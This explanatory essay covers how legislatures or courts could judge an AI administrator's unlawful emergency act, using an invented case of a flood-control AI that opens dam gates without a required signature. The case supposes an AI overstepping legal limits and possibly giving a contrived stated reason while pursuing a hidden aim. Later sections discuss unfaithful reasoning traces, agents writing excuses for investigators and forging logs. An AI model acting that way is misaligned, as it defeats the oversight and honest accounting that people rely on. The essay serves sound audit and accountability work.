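# Decision logs and reasoning traces as evidence for judging an AI administrator's emergency conduct

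## An AI administrator that broke the law and the body that must judge it

An AI administrator is an AI system that exercises public powers rather than only advising officials. It might run a region's flood defences or power grid, under laws that fix what it may do alone and what needs a person's signature. In an emergency it may commit an extra-legal act, which is one that the law forbids or that no law authorises. The ratifying body is the parliament, court, inquiry or electorate that then has to approve or condemn the act.

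The ratifying body will want to know why the system acted. With a human official, it would read the papers and then question the official. An AI system leaves different material: a log of its actions, often the reasoning it wrote while deciding, and the model itself, which engineers can run again. Nobody knows how useful this material would be, because no ratifying body has yet judged an AI administrator. The available evidence comes from research on AI models, investigations in 2026 of AI systems that broke rules, and inquiries into human officials.

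### The invented reservoir case

In an invented case, an AI system runs flood control for a reservoir. It can lower the water by flooding a farmed relief area, but the law requires an order signed by the minister or the deputy. At 01:00 the forecast gives a 20% chance that the dam fails by dawn, which would kill about 500 people. The system calls the minister twice, gets no answer, and never calls the deputy. At 02:10 it opens the gates. Two people in the relief area die, and the dam holds.

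In its reasoning that night, the system wrote that no lawful option was left and that lives were at stake. A rival explanation is that its designers had built it to avoid damage to the dam, and that it would have opened the gates anyway, no matter who lived below.

Both explanations fit everything the system did. In the first, the stated reason in the written reasoning was also the operative reason, the one that made the difference. In the second, the system had already decided what to do, and the written reasoning gave a respectable justification for it. The system did not call the deputy, whose signature was a lawful route, and this is some evidence against the first explanation. It does not prove the second, because the system could have overlooked the deputy, as a tired duty officer might, and still opened the gates for the sake of the 500.

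The answer matters a good deal, and not only to the two families. An official who acted from a bad motive can be replaced, but software tends to stay in use, and a system that floods farmland to protect the dam itself would do the same when the dam's failure threatened nobody.

### Acting outside the law and answering for it

The idea that rulers may break the law to save the public is old. In *Chaos and Rules*, the legal scholar Oren Gross (2003) developed it into a model after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On Gross's account, constitutional states had relied on two kinds of answer to emergencies. One keeps the ordinary law in force unchanged, which Gross thinks naive or hypocritical because governments facing disaster do what they believe necessary anyway. The other adapts the law to the crisis through emergency statutes or indulgent readings by the courts. Gross objects that the adapted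 rules outlast the crisis and spread into ordinary law.

Gross's alternative, the "extra-legal measures" model, leaves the rule as strict as it was. An official who believes public safety requires breaking the rule does so and says so openly. The people then decide what follows, directly or through their representatives. Gross calls this *ex post* ratification, or approval after the event.

The model separates two questions. The "obvious question" is what to do, and the official answers it by weighing consequences. The "tragic question", a term Gross takes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is whether any of the available courses is free from serious moral wrong. An official can answer the obvious question correctly and still have done a wrong that she must account for. The public gives its verdict only later, so she has to act without knowing whether she will lose her post or face a lawsuit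 or a prosecution. That uncertainty discourages officials from breaking the law without ruling it out when the stakes are high enough. John Locke's older theory of prerogative had no such deterrent. Locke supposed that the people had tacitly agreed in advance to let their rulers act against the law for the public good, whereas Gross wants the public to approve the particular act explicitly, after the fact.

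Ratification can be, for example, a statute of indemnity, a pardon, a prosecutor's decision not to charge, or the re-election of a leader who has admitted the act. It need not make the act lawful. Gross's example is George Little, an American naval captain who seized a Danish ship during hostilities with France, under a presidential order that went beyond the statute it relied on. In 1804 the Supreme Court held the seizure illegal and upheld the damages against him, and Congress then repaid him from the Treasury. If the public condemns the act or never decides, the official remains exposed to legal consequences.

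Gross confined his argument to violent crises such as war, rebellion and terrorism, and expressly excluded natural disasters. It seems possible to extend his model to disasters, since the sequence of act, disclosure and verdict doesn't require an enemy. The model's deterrent is harder to apply to an AI administrator at a dam, because it depends on officials who fear prosecution or the loss of a career, and software has no career to lose. Any deterrence that remains has to apply to the people who designed, bought and supervised the system.

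The model also has critics in legal theory. McCardle (2022), in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, objects that it opens a space in which the state acts with no legal authority, and that it treats victims badly. A court's judgment is normally final, and its public finding restores some dignity to a person the state has wronged. The finding is worth less if a legislature or an electorate may later overturn its meaning. Gross accepts that victims could still collect compensation after ratification, but McCardle thinks they are owed more than money. He would have courts decide whether the illegal act was consistent with fundamental constitutional principles. In the invented reservoir case, the families of the two people who died might well prefer to have a court judge the act rather than the public. Either body would judge after the event and depend on evidence about what happened and why.

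### Two precedents

Fort Sumter fell to the Confederates in April 1861, while Congress was out of session, and President Abraham Lincoln took military steps without its approval. In the *July 4th Message to Congress*, Lincoln wrote that he believed the first call for 75,000 militia and the blockade of southern ports were strictly legal. He had later called for three-year volunteers and made large additions to the regular army and navy "whether strictly legal or not", trusting that Congress would ratify these steps. He sent departmental reports with the message and offered to supply anything omitted and any further facts that Congress thought important.

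On 6 August, in the third section of an act about soldiers' pay, the U.S. Congress approved the president's acts, proclamations and orders on the army, the navy, the militia and the volunteers, and gave them the same effect as if it had authorised them beforehand. The section does not mention Lincoln's most disputed measure, which was allowing his commanding general to suspend habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner can make a court examine the detention. Lincoln did not ask for forgiveness for this measure. He argued that the Constitution permitted the suspension in a rebellion and that no law had been violated.

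Lincoln's conduct in 1861 fits the model only in part, as Gross acknowledges. In 1864 Lincoln wrote that measures otherwise unconstitutional might become lawful by being indispensable to preserving the nation. Under that doctrine, an indispensable measure is already lawful, so nobody needs to ratify it.

British practice was more routine. From 1794 to 1801 Parliament repeatedly suspended the right of people held on suspicion of treason to demand release or a speedy trial. The suspension did not make unlawful arrests lawful, so ministers and constables responsible for them could still be sued once it lapsed. In 1801 Parliament passed an Act of Indemnity to protect them. The constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey described such acts as retrospective statutes that make unlawful conduct lawful. He thought that in times of invasion or tumult ministers should break the law if they must and rely on Parliament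 for an indemnity.

Dicey noted that officials could not be sure of an indemnity, because Parliament might refuse one if it suspected gross abuse, and that the protection depended on the act's wording. The 1801 act covered the arrest and detention of suspected traitors, but in Dicey's view an official who had treated a prisoner with reckless cruelty could still have gone to trial. Yet he conceded that suspending habeas corpus gave the executive something close to arbitrary power when everyone expected an indemnity to follow. This is a difficulty for Gross, who relies on uncertainty about forgiveness to restrain officials. If ratifying bodies approved every AI administrator that could show a plausible paragraph about saving lives, they would give AI administrators similar power, and developers might learn what sort of paragraph wins approval.

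### Why candour needs a record

Gross argues that an extra-legal act can be ratified only if it aimed at the public good and the official discloses it openly and fully. The first condition concerns purpose, so the ratifying body must ask why the official acted (the exact legal tests of necessity and motive vary). Disclosure makes it possible to answer that question. Gross adds that having to give reasons later also restrains the official beforehand, since some acts are hard to explain in public.

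Officials are not always candid, however. Thomas Jefferson, whom Gross quotes on the duty of officers to throw themselves on the justice of their country, admitted in a private letter that he believed the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 went beyond the Constitution. Gross acknowledges in a footnote the objection that an official who is prepared to override the law in an emergency may override the duty of candour too. The practical safeguard is a record that someone other than the official can check. Congress had Lincoln's message, but it also had reports from three departments and could count the army's troops.

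An AI administrator needs that safeguard more than Lincoln did, because it has no reputation for honesty built over a political career and no oath binds it. For an AI system, full disclosure can only mean that the records exist and that the ratifying body can access them.

### The records an AI administrator leaves

The action log records what the system received, including messages from people and other programs, what it did, and when. Ordinary software around the AI model writes the log, adding a line whenever a forecast arrives or the model issues a command. In the invented reservoir case, it would show the 01:00 forecast, the two unanswered calls, the gate command at 02:10, and no call to the deputy. A human duty officer leaves similar evidence in telephone records and a duty book, but he writes the book himself and leaves things out. The model does not normally write its own log, which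 makes the log especially valuable as evidence. However, the log contains only what engineers chose to capture, and a line recording a gate command doesn't show why the model issued it.

If an AI administrator's motive is written down anywhere, it is in the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards a decision. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use intermediate steps it has written out, as a person does in long division. Developers train models to work this way because it improves results on hard problems. Ministers leave no comparable record, because officials deliberate mostly in their heads and often write what they do put on paper with a later reader in mind. In the invented reservoir case, the model wrote its trace before the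 gates opened and before anyone had died. But much of a model's computation never becomes text, and experiments are needed to determine whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reports the considerations that produced the decision.

The ratifying body may never see the trace itself. Some model providers keep the full text to themselves and show customers a summary, typically written by another model. The summary is like a civil servant's minutes of a meeting, except that an inquiry cannot summon the model that wrote it. Suppose the original trace in the invented case mentioned the cost of repairing the dam once, in passing. A brief summary could easily omit that line, even though it matters most.

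An after-the-fact account is an explanation that the system, or anyone else, gives after the act. A human official's account is testimony. It draws on first-hand memory, which is self-serving, but the official can be cross-examined under threat of perjury. A language model questioned a week later generally has no memory of the emergency beyond the text that the questioner or a stored file supplies. It composes its answer from the log and the trace, and another reader of those documents might have produced the same one. If the provider has since updated the model, a different model is answering. The operator's engineers and the provider's staff can also give accounts from memory, but they have their own interests.

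The last kind of record is the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally for every token it reads or writes. They are the closest thing to a recording of the decision as it happened. An inquiry into a minister would need a brain scan taken at the critical moment to have anything comparable. Systems in ordinary use discard activations almost at once because they take up so much storage. An analyst who has the same model and the exact text it processed can compute them again, to within small rounding differences, so a ratifying body loses them for good only if the model or the text is gone. Researchers can identify some patterns in activations that correspond to particular concepts, and they might look for one connected with damage to the dam. But members of a parliament could not examine such a finding themselves, as they could a letter, and would have to rely on expert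 witnesses.

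## What the ratifying body has to establish

A ratifying body has to break the question of whether an act was justified into findings of fact, because no record can show justification directly. Lawyers have already worked out much of this breakdown for states and people who plead necessity, which means admitting to breaking a rule but arguing that obeying it would have let something worse happen.

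One statement of the plea of necessity is Article 25 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which covers states that break obligations to other states. The act must have been the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not have seriously harmed an essential interest of another state or of the international community. *State responsibility* (International Law Commission, 2001) explains the article clause by clause. The Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the article, chose negative wording (a state may not plead necessity "unless") because it feared abuse.

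The other statement comes from Israel's criminal code, which the Supreme Court of Israel applied in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999). The case concerned security interrogators who shook suspects violently and tied them in painful positions. The government argued that necessity made this lawful when a hidden bomb was about to go off. The code excuses an act that was immediately necessary "for the purpose of saving" someone's life, liberty, body or property from a substantial danger of serious harm, if there was no alternative.

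Article 25 and the Israeli code together supply most of a usable list, though neither was written with software in mind and neither would bind a parliament judging an AI administrator. Both require a serious and pressing danger and the absence of a lawful alternative. Article 25 also requires a weighing of harms, and the Israeli code requires that the act be meant to save people. That purpose implies an honest belief in the danger, since nobody can act to save people from a danger they do not believe in. Gross's extra-legal measures model adds openness afterwards as a condition of ratification.

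### Danger, alternatives and harm

The danger must be "objectively established and not merely apprehended as possible", in the Commission's words, and the state that acted is not the sole judge of it. The Commission did accept some uncertainty. It noted that informed experts may disagree about, for example, the safety of large structures, and thought the plea could still succeed if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly established the danger.

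The 20% forecast in the invented reservoir case does not fit that wording easily, because it also means the dam had an 80% chance of surviving the night. A ratifying body would probably still accept that a 20% chance of 500 deaths is itself a grave peril, though a stricter one might not. The Supreme Court of Israel was prepared to call the need to act immediate even if a bomb would not explode for days or weeks, but only if the danger was certain to materialise. Under either standard, the evidence is the forecast and its arrival time in the action log, together with whatever other forecasters and dam engineers knew that night.

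A state also loses the plea if it contributed substantially to the emergency. Hungary stopped work on a system of dams on the Danube that a treaty obliged it to build, and pleaded necessity before the International Court of Justice. The court found that Hungary had helped cause the situation. By the same reasoning, an AI administrator that had let the reservoir fill improperly for a week could not rely on the forecast at 01:00, so the ratifying body needs log entries from well before that night.

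Under the Commission's strict rule, the plea fails if another lawful course existed, even a costlier or less convenient one, and that includes getting help from somebody else. Its commentary describes how the British government bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a stranded oil tanker, in March 1967 to burn off oil that threatened the English coast. Britain offered no legal argument, but it stressed the extreme danger and said that everything else had failed. Others could at least check that claim against the earlier salvage attempts, and no state protested. The reservoir system would have more trouble showing that it had no alternative, because its log contains no call to the deputy. Telephone records and the deputy's evidence could establish whether a call would have got through.

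The interest that the act protected must outweigh the interests it damaged, and the Commission calls for a reasonable assessment of both, not just the view of whoever acted. A 20% chance of 500 deaths is an expected loss of 100 lives. The ratifying body should compare that with the number of deaths the system had reason to expect in the relief area at 02:10, which may have been more or fewer than the two that occurred. The act must also go no further than the danger required. Gate positions and water levels in the log would show whether the system opened the gates too wide or left them open too long. Even a successful plea leaves open whether the victims should receive compensation, as Hungary conceded in the Danube case.

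A ratifying body could make nearly all of these findings without the reasoning trace, but the trace can supply leads. For example, if the system wrote that the deputy was on a flight, that would explain the missing call, and the body could check the claim with the airline.

### Belief, purpose and openness

Engineers can confirm from the log whether the text the model processed that night included the deputy's name and number. If those details were missing, whoever set the system up is at fault. If they were included, the system either overlooked the deputy or decided not to call, and the log looks the same in both cases. Only the reasoning trace, or tests on the model itself, could distinguish an honest mistake from a choice.

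Purpose is harder still to establish, because an actor may face a real danger and have exhausted the alternatives, yet have acted for another reason. In 1837, British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a vessel carrying recruits and supplies to insurgents in Canada. Secretary of State Daniel Webster replied that Britain had to prove that a necessity of self-defence had actually caused its forces' actions, not just that such a necessity could have been found. Modern proposals keep this requirement. Westbrook (2019), in *Legality and Morality in International Law*, summarises the legal scholar Harold Koh's test for military intervention without UN Security Council approval, which requires the intervening states to have exhausted other remedies and to use only necessary and proportionate force "for genuinely humanitarian purposes".

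In the invented reservoir case, Webster's question is whether the danger to the 500 people was the actual reason for opening the gates. The evidence would have to come from the trace, experiments on the model, and the documents where the designers set out what they wanted the system to do.

Those documents also matter because of a ruling by the Supreme Court of Israel. The court held that necessity can excuse an investigator after the event but cannot authorise the government to issue directives in advance on when investigators may use force. It described the defence as covering an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event. If officials can foresee a situation and write rules for it, the legislature must authorise the rules.

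An AI administrator's conduct in an emergency may not be improvised. Suppose its engineers had instructed it to open a dam's gates whenever the risk to the dam passed 15%. In opening them, it would have been carrying out a standing order that no legislature had passed, and the plea of necessity would fit badly even if the engineers cared only about saving lives. The position is less clear with a general-purpose model, since its behaviour comes partly from broad training and nobody may have considered dams. The ratifying body would have to find out how specifically the AI had been prepared for such an emergency. The more specific the preparation, the more the inquiry should concern the people who wrote the instruction.

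Openness afterwards is the easiest of these findings to make. An official can disclose an act without admitting that it broke the law, but Westbrook, who applies Gross's model to the American, British and French missile strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018, requires both. The Syrian case fits that requirement awkwardly, because Britain maintained that the 2018 strikes were lawful. An AI administrator could meet the requirement easily by sending the minister, the deputy and the dam's owner a message at 02:10 saying that it was opening the gates and that nobody with authority had signed. The log would show whether it sent the message. After that, openness depends on the operator and the model's provider, who hold the records.

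### Whether the reason should count

Not everyone accepts that a ratifying body should ask about purpose, which the text of Article 25 does not mention. A body that followed the article would examine only what the system knew, what else it could have done and what harm resulted. One reason to limit the inquiry this way is that the system's purpose does not change who died in the relief area or the fact that the 500 people downstream survived. Another is that findings about purpose rest on the weakest evidence, so a verdict that depends on them is more likely to be wrong than one that depends on telephone records.

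One reason to ask about purpose is that the necessity plea can be abused. The Commission records that abuses of the plea in the nineteenth century turned many writers against it, and it cites the German chancellor's speech of 4 August 1914, which declared that necessity knows no law. A government that wanted farmland flooded for its own reasons could wait for a bad forecast. All the outward conditions might then be met even though the emergency was a pretext. Knowing the purpose also helps predict future conduct, which matters because the same program may be running at several dams.

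A body that wants to predict the system's behaviour has to form theories about its purpose. Someone who would ignore purpose can reasonably object that engineers can run the same model through a hundred other simulated emergencies, which nobody could do with a minister, and see what it does without deciding what motivated it on the night. But the engineers have to choose which emergencies to simulate. A simulation in which the dam is failing and the valley below is empty would distinguish protecting the dam from protecting people, but it would occur only to someone who already suspected that the dam was what the system was really protecting. The body can test its theories with such simulations, so it need not rely on what the system wrote.

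The ratifying body has two decisions to make, and separating them narrows the disagreement. The first is whether to approve the opening of the gates. A parliament could reasonably approve it on the outward facts alone, unless its own law makes purpose part of the test, as the Israeli code does. The second is whether to leave the system in charge of the reservoir. It would be reckless to make that decision without considering evidence that the system was protecting the concrete.

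### American courts and stated reasons

Since the 1940s, courts reviewing the decisions of American government agencies have been developing rules for how far to rely on the reasons officials give. Those cases involved agencies accused of misusing their legal powers, so the rules apply to an extra-legal act only by analogy. Some of the reasoning behind the rules fits an AI administrator better than it fits human officials, but some of it does not fit an AI at all.

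The U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) concerned the managers of a utility holding company who had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the agency was considering their plans to reorganise it. The agency found no fraud, but it refused to let them exchange these shares for stock in the new company, as other holders could, because it said principles of fairness established by the courts forbade it. The Court found no such principle in the precedents. The agency also defended its order on a different ground, its long experience of reorganisations. The Court would not uphold the order on that basis, because it judges an order on the grounds on which the record shows the agency acted. The agency then rewrote its reasoning and reached the same result, and in 1947 the Court let the order stand.

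The rationale in *Chenery* is that Congress had entrusted the judgment to the agency, so a court that supplied a better reason would have been making the decision itself. That rationale does not apply to the reservoir, where the law entrusted the decision to the minister or the deputy and gave the system no judgment for a court to respect. A parliament asked to ratify the act is free to approve it for a reason of its own. It also cannot send the decision back for better reasoning, as the court did, once the valley has flooded. The ban on substitute reasons is still worth keeping because an operator's lawyers can always improve on the justification the system gave at the time, and a language model can produce ten improved versions in a minute. One of those versions may give a parliament good grounds for approving the outcome, but it does not show why the system opened the gates.

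The U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) also requires that an official's decision be reviewed on the record he had when he made it. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane highway that would destroy 26 acres of a 342-acre park in Memphis. Federal law forbade this unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the plan did everything possible to limit the harm, so two of the findings on the ratifying body's list were already in the statute. The Secretary published no findings on either. In court the government relied on sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit, which the justices dismissed as "post hoc" rationalisations. They ordered a review based on the full record. The review had to consider, among other questions, whether the Secretary could reasonably have believed that no feasible alternative existed, which a judge can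 determine from maps and engineering reports.

This preference for records made at the time applies to AI administrators with little change. People who write statements for a lawsuit already know what they need to prove, and a model that explains its conduct at an inquiry is in the same position.

American courts have been much more reluctant to question officials about their thinking. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a trial court had let businesses at the Kansas City stockyards question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he set the maximum rates they could charge, including how thoroughly he had studied the record and how he had consulted his subordinates. The Supreme Court held the questioning improper because courts and agencies are partners in administering justice and should respect each other's independence. *Overton Park* later set the limits of the rule. A challenger needs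 a strong showing of bad faith to question officials who made findings when they decided, but if they made no findings, questioning them may be the only way to review the decision.

Very little of the reasoning in *Morgan* applies to a machine. A reservoir controller is not a partner of the courts whose independence they should respect, and reading its trace doesn't take up an official's time. An action log routinely records which documents the decision-maker received and whom it consulted, matters the stockyard businesses were not allowed to ask about. Officials whose messages appear in the same log can still claim protection. The danger is that a ratifying body will apply the *Overton Park* limit by analogy, treating the trace as findings made at the time and refusing to inquire beyond it without proof of bad faith. American courts presume that officials have acted properly, but no one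 has established grounds for a similar presumption about AI models' reasoning traces, so a ratifying body should feel free to test one from the start.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) comes closest to the ratifying body's problem. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The justices first found the decision reasonable on its face, then turned to more than 12,000 pages of internal papers. Ross had begun pursuing the question about a week after taking office, and the papers from that period contain no hint of voting rights. The department's policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". Staff tried to get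 a request from two other offices, neither of which enforces the act, before the Justice Department sent one that drew heavily on contributions from Commerce.

The court found that the stated reason seemed "contrived" and sent the matter back to the department. The vote was five to four, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census* quotes the majority's explanation that agencies must give reasons so that courts and the public can examine genuine ones, and that accepting contrived reasons would reduce judicial review to "an empty ritual". In a dissent reported in Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back*, Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise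 adequate reason, and he expected opponents of later governments to make full use of the precedent.

The majority's rationale applies fully to an AI administrator, since a trace that merely sounds right is useless to anyone trying to find out why the administrator acted. The majority's method is just as valuable. The justices compared Ross's stated reason with the order of events and found that the two did not match, although they never learned why he wanted the question and nobody took his sworn testimony. A ratifying body could likewise use the log alone to reject the reservoir system's statement that no lawful option was left, without proving that the system was protecting the dam. The U.S. Supreme Court also cautioned that a court may not reject a stated reason merely because the official had unstated reasons too. Similarly, one line in the trace about the cost of repairs would not show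 that the 500 lives made no difference.

The comparison worked in the census case because people had spent months writing to one another in search of a reason. The reservoir system had 70 minutes and nobody to persuade, and a model can arrive at a justification without corresponding with anyone. A log with nothing suspicious in it is therefore weaker evidence of the system's sincerity than a clean file would be of a minister's.

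The table applies each finding to the invented reservoir case on the facts known so far.

| Finding | Records that could settle it | Position in the invented reservoir case |
|---|---|---|
| Grave and imminent danger | Forecasts in the action log, other forecasts from that night, engineers' evidence, log entries for the preceding days | Probably established by the 20% forecast, unless the system had helped to cause the emergency |
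| No lawful alternative | Action log, telephone records, the deputy's evidence | Not established: the system never called the deputy. It could still be, if the deputy was out of reach |
| Harm in proportion | Gate positions and water levels, information about who was in the relief area | Likely, given an expected loss of 100 lives downstream, but open until the body knows what deaths the system had reason to expect and whether a smaller release would have been enough |
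| Honest belief | Reasoning trace compared with the information in the log, tests on the model | Open: the trace states that no lawful option was left, but the system may have overlooked the deputy or chosen not to call |
| Proper purpose | Reasoning trace, tests on the model, design documents and instructions | Open: saving the 500 people and protecting the dam both fit what the system did |
| Openness afterwards | Messages sent from 02:10 onwards, disclosures by the operator and the provider | Unknown: it depends on whether the system reported at once that nobody had signed, and on what the companies release |

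## What the log must contain and how to check that it is intact

Five of the six findings a ratifying body must make depend at least partly on the action log. The log can support them only if engineers decided beforehand to record the right facts and nobody has since altered or removed entries.

### Five conditions for a usable log

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. The paper covers AI agents, which are models that act on the world through software tools.

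Action recoverability means that the log records every action that matters in enough detail to reconstruct it. A log fails this condition if it records that the agent queried a database but not what it asked or what came back. A line in the reservoir log would also fail if it recorded a gate command without the gate position.

Lifecycle coverage means that the log also records the circumstances of the agent's actions, including failed attempts, refusals, approvals and handovers. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions but omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first email and that a person approved the second. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was working normally or getting round a rule.

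Responsibility attribution means the log links each action to the person, other agent or outside service that initiated it. Evidence integrity means nobody can alter the record unnoticed. Policy checkability means the log contains enough information to determine mechanically whether the agent obeyed a particular rule.

An auditor who checks a rule against a log can find that the agent obeyed it, that the agent broke it, or that the log lacks the information to decide. In their work on policy checkability, Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if a field needed to decide it is missing from every relevant entry, however many events the log contains.

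In the invented reservoir case, one test of whether the system had a lawful alternative is whether it called every authorised signatory whose number it had. The system never called the deputy, so it failed this test if the text the model received included the deputy's number, and passed otherwise. If the log omits that text, a reviewer cannot tell whether the system passed, even if the log records the water level for every second of the night.

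The result covers only what an auditor can decide from the log alone. The operator may have a backup of the contact list, but a ratifying body that used it would be relying on a document from a party with an interest in the outcome. The result also covers only rules that a machine could check, such as "call every signatory", and not rules such as "do no more harm than the danger requires".

A missing entry may mean that a step never happened or that nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues concede that their measure of coverage cannot distinguish the two, and they suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help. If no call to the deputy is logged, that shows the system made no call only if the log covered every telephone line available to it.

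Few existing systems seem to come close to meeting these conditions. None of the tools and frameworks that Nian and colleagues compared with their own covered all five, and only two offered any protection against tampering. The team also cites a scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, made with its own software, which found 617 security flaws and classed 269 as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. These flaws are only indirect evidence about the logs, but an agent whose tools accept unchecked input can hardly produce a trustworthy record. The team did not examine commercial systems, which may be better or worse. The principle itself is hardly in dispute. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list auditability among ten principles for managing AI agents, in a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

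Good logging need not slow a system down much. Nian and colleagues report testing Aegis, another of their programs, which intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, checks it against the rules and writes a signed record. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than about 23 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, and the reservoir system had 70 minutes. Aegis recorded which program carried out each action but not the full chain of delegation behind it. The team has not yet done a complete audit of a deployed system.

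### What a later replay needs

Engineers need more than an ordinary log to run the model again from a recorded point. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) lists the requirements, which include the exact version of the model, every input it received, and the state of any outside source it consulted and when. The log should also label whether each tool is safe to use again, since a replay must not open real gates.

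The sampling settings matter because a model usually picks each token partly at random. Engineers can reduce the randomness by making the model always choose the most probable token, and they can fix the starting point of the random number generator. Mahale warns that doing both still does not guarantee an identical run. The output can also vary with the type of chip, the software version and how the provider's computers group different customers' requests, so the log has to describe that equipment too. Recording where each random choice came from takes no extra work if engineers plan for it at the design stage, but they cannot add it later.

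Mahale derived this list from the mathematics of replay, and no provider has tried to comply with it. Losing the random choices matters less than losing the model version or the inputs, because engineers can still run the same model on the same inputs several hundred times and report how often it opens the gates. An operator that rents its model should insist that the provider keep the exact version, because providers sometimes update models without telling customers.

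### A hash chain worked by hand

The standard protection against tampering is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the logging software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so every fingerprint depends on everything earlier in the log.

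As a toy example, we can write each of three entries from the invented reservoir case as a number. To get an entry's fingerprint, we multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the entry's number, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. For the first entry, we use zero as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: 20% chance that the dam fails | 20 | 7 × 0 + 20 = 20 | 20 |
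| Two unanswered calls to the minister | 2 | 7 × 20 + 2 = 142; remainder 45 | 45 |
| Gates opened at 02:10 | 210 | 7 × 45 + 210 = 525; remainder 40 | 40 |

If someone later changes the forecast to 50% to make the danger look worse, an auditor who repeats the first calculation will get 50 instead of the stored fingerprint, 20. If the forger also replaces that fingerprint, the second calculation will give 61 instead of the logged 45. Deleting the entry about the minister would also be detected, because the last fingerprint would come out as 59 instead of 40.

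A forger who controls the whole log can avoid detection by recalculating every fingerprint. With the 50% forecast, the fingerprints become 50, 61 and 55, and the rebuilt log passes every check. The forger can also delete the last entry, the one about the gates, which leaves a valid chain of two entries ending in 45.

Real systems use much stronger functions than the toy one, which has only 97 possible results. Aegis uses SHA-256, whose fingerprints are so long that finding a second entry with the same fingerprint is not practical. But a stronger function does not help detect a log that has been rebuilt or shortened. Digital signatures let an outsider check who produced the log, but anyone who holds the signing key can sign a rebuilt version. The remedy is to send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the operator's control. If the clerk of the parliament had received the number 40 at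 02:11, the clerk could tell that a log ending in 55 or 45 had been altered.

### Entries that nobody wrote

A log can be incomplete even if its hash chain shows that it is intact. Every hash would still match if the logging software had never captured the deputy's number, or if an engineer had set it to ignore a second telephone line.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a logging design that assumes the parties under investigation produce the record. An agent that expects an investigation may write excuses into its reasoning, and whoever runs the logging software may leave things out.

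The design therefore places the recording outside the agents' control. Separate programs, called witnesses, stand at five points that an agent must pass through to act: running the model, using a tool, sending a message to another agent, writing to its memory and delegating a task. The witnesses keep their signing keys in protected hardware and do not follow instructions in the material they record. They number the entries on each channel in order, so if telephone entry 44 arrives straight after entry 42, it is immediately clear that entry 43 is missing. The witnesses also continuously publish fingerprints in an outside log that accepts additions but no deletions.

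An operator who had corrupted the witness could skip an event and number the rest without a gap. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no design confined to a single organisation can defeat a dishonest recorder. They propose that the model's provider, the tool suppliers and the operator each keep a witnessed log, so that a false version in one conflicts with the others. In the invented reservoir case, the telephone company's records could serve the same purpose, since they would show any call to the deputy that the operator had removed from the log.

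Before the system starts work, the operator also signs and publishes a "readiness profile". It lists the channels the witnesses will cover, the channels the operator knows they will miss, the material it will save for replay, and how long it will keep the records. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that nobody ever kept from evidence that has gone missing. Suppose the reservoir system's operator promised in the profile to save all text sent to the model, and the text from 01:00 to 02:10 is absent. Someone then has to explain the loss. If the operator made no such promise, the investigator can infer little about that night from the gap, and the fault lies with the people who designed and approved the logging.

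The profile also limits what an investigator may conclude. Under the scheme, an intact and complete log from one witness supports only a description of events. A claim about causes also needs replays, and a claim that names a responsible party needs independent witnesses in separate organisations. A parliament need not accept such strict limits, because it can also question the deputy and read the operator's emails. It should still notice when its case against a named company rests entirely on a log kept by that company's rival.

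HANSARD is a design that Sardianos and colleagues have not tested as a working system. They leave open whether an operator could record this much at full working speed. Its guarantee of completeness also covers only the channels that have a witness. If an engineer at the dam opened a valve by hand, the action could go unrecorded without leaving a gap in the entry numbers.

### Logging during the emergency

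A storm that threatens a dam can also cut the network that carries the log's fingerprints outside the system. An AI administrator may then have to act while its logging is failing.

Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose that an agent should make no lasting change, such as storing a memory or approving a plan, without first writing a record. They compare the record to an aircraft's flight recorder. In their invented flood-rescue example, a model confidently predicts that a plan will succeed, but checks show that the prediction has little support. The system holds the plan back and requests a drone observation, then adds a correction to the record without overwriting the original claim. Keeping both entries would be valuable to a ratifying body, which has to find out what the system believed at each moment, not just at the end.

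If the rule were applied literally at the reservoir, the gates would stay shut whenever the recorder failed, and 500 people might die. But if the system could act unrecorded, an operator with something to hide would benefit from a recorder that failed at the right time. A sensible compromise is a recorder at the dam with its own power supply, which records each command before the gates move and sends out its fingerprints when the connection returns. The legislature or minister that authorises the system should decide beforehand what the system may do if this recorder also fails.

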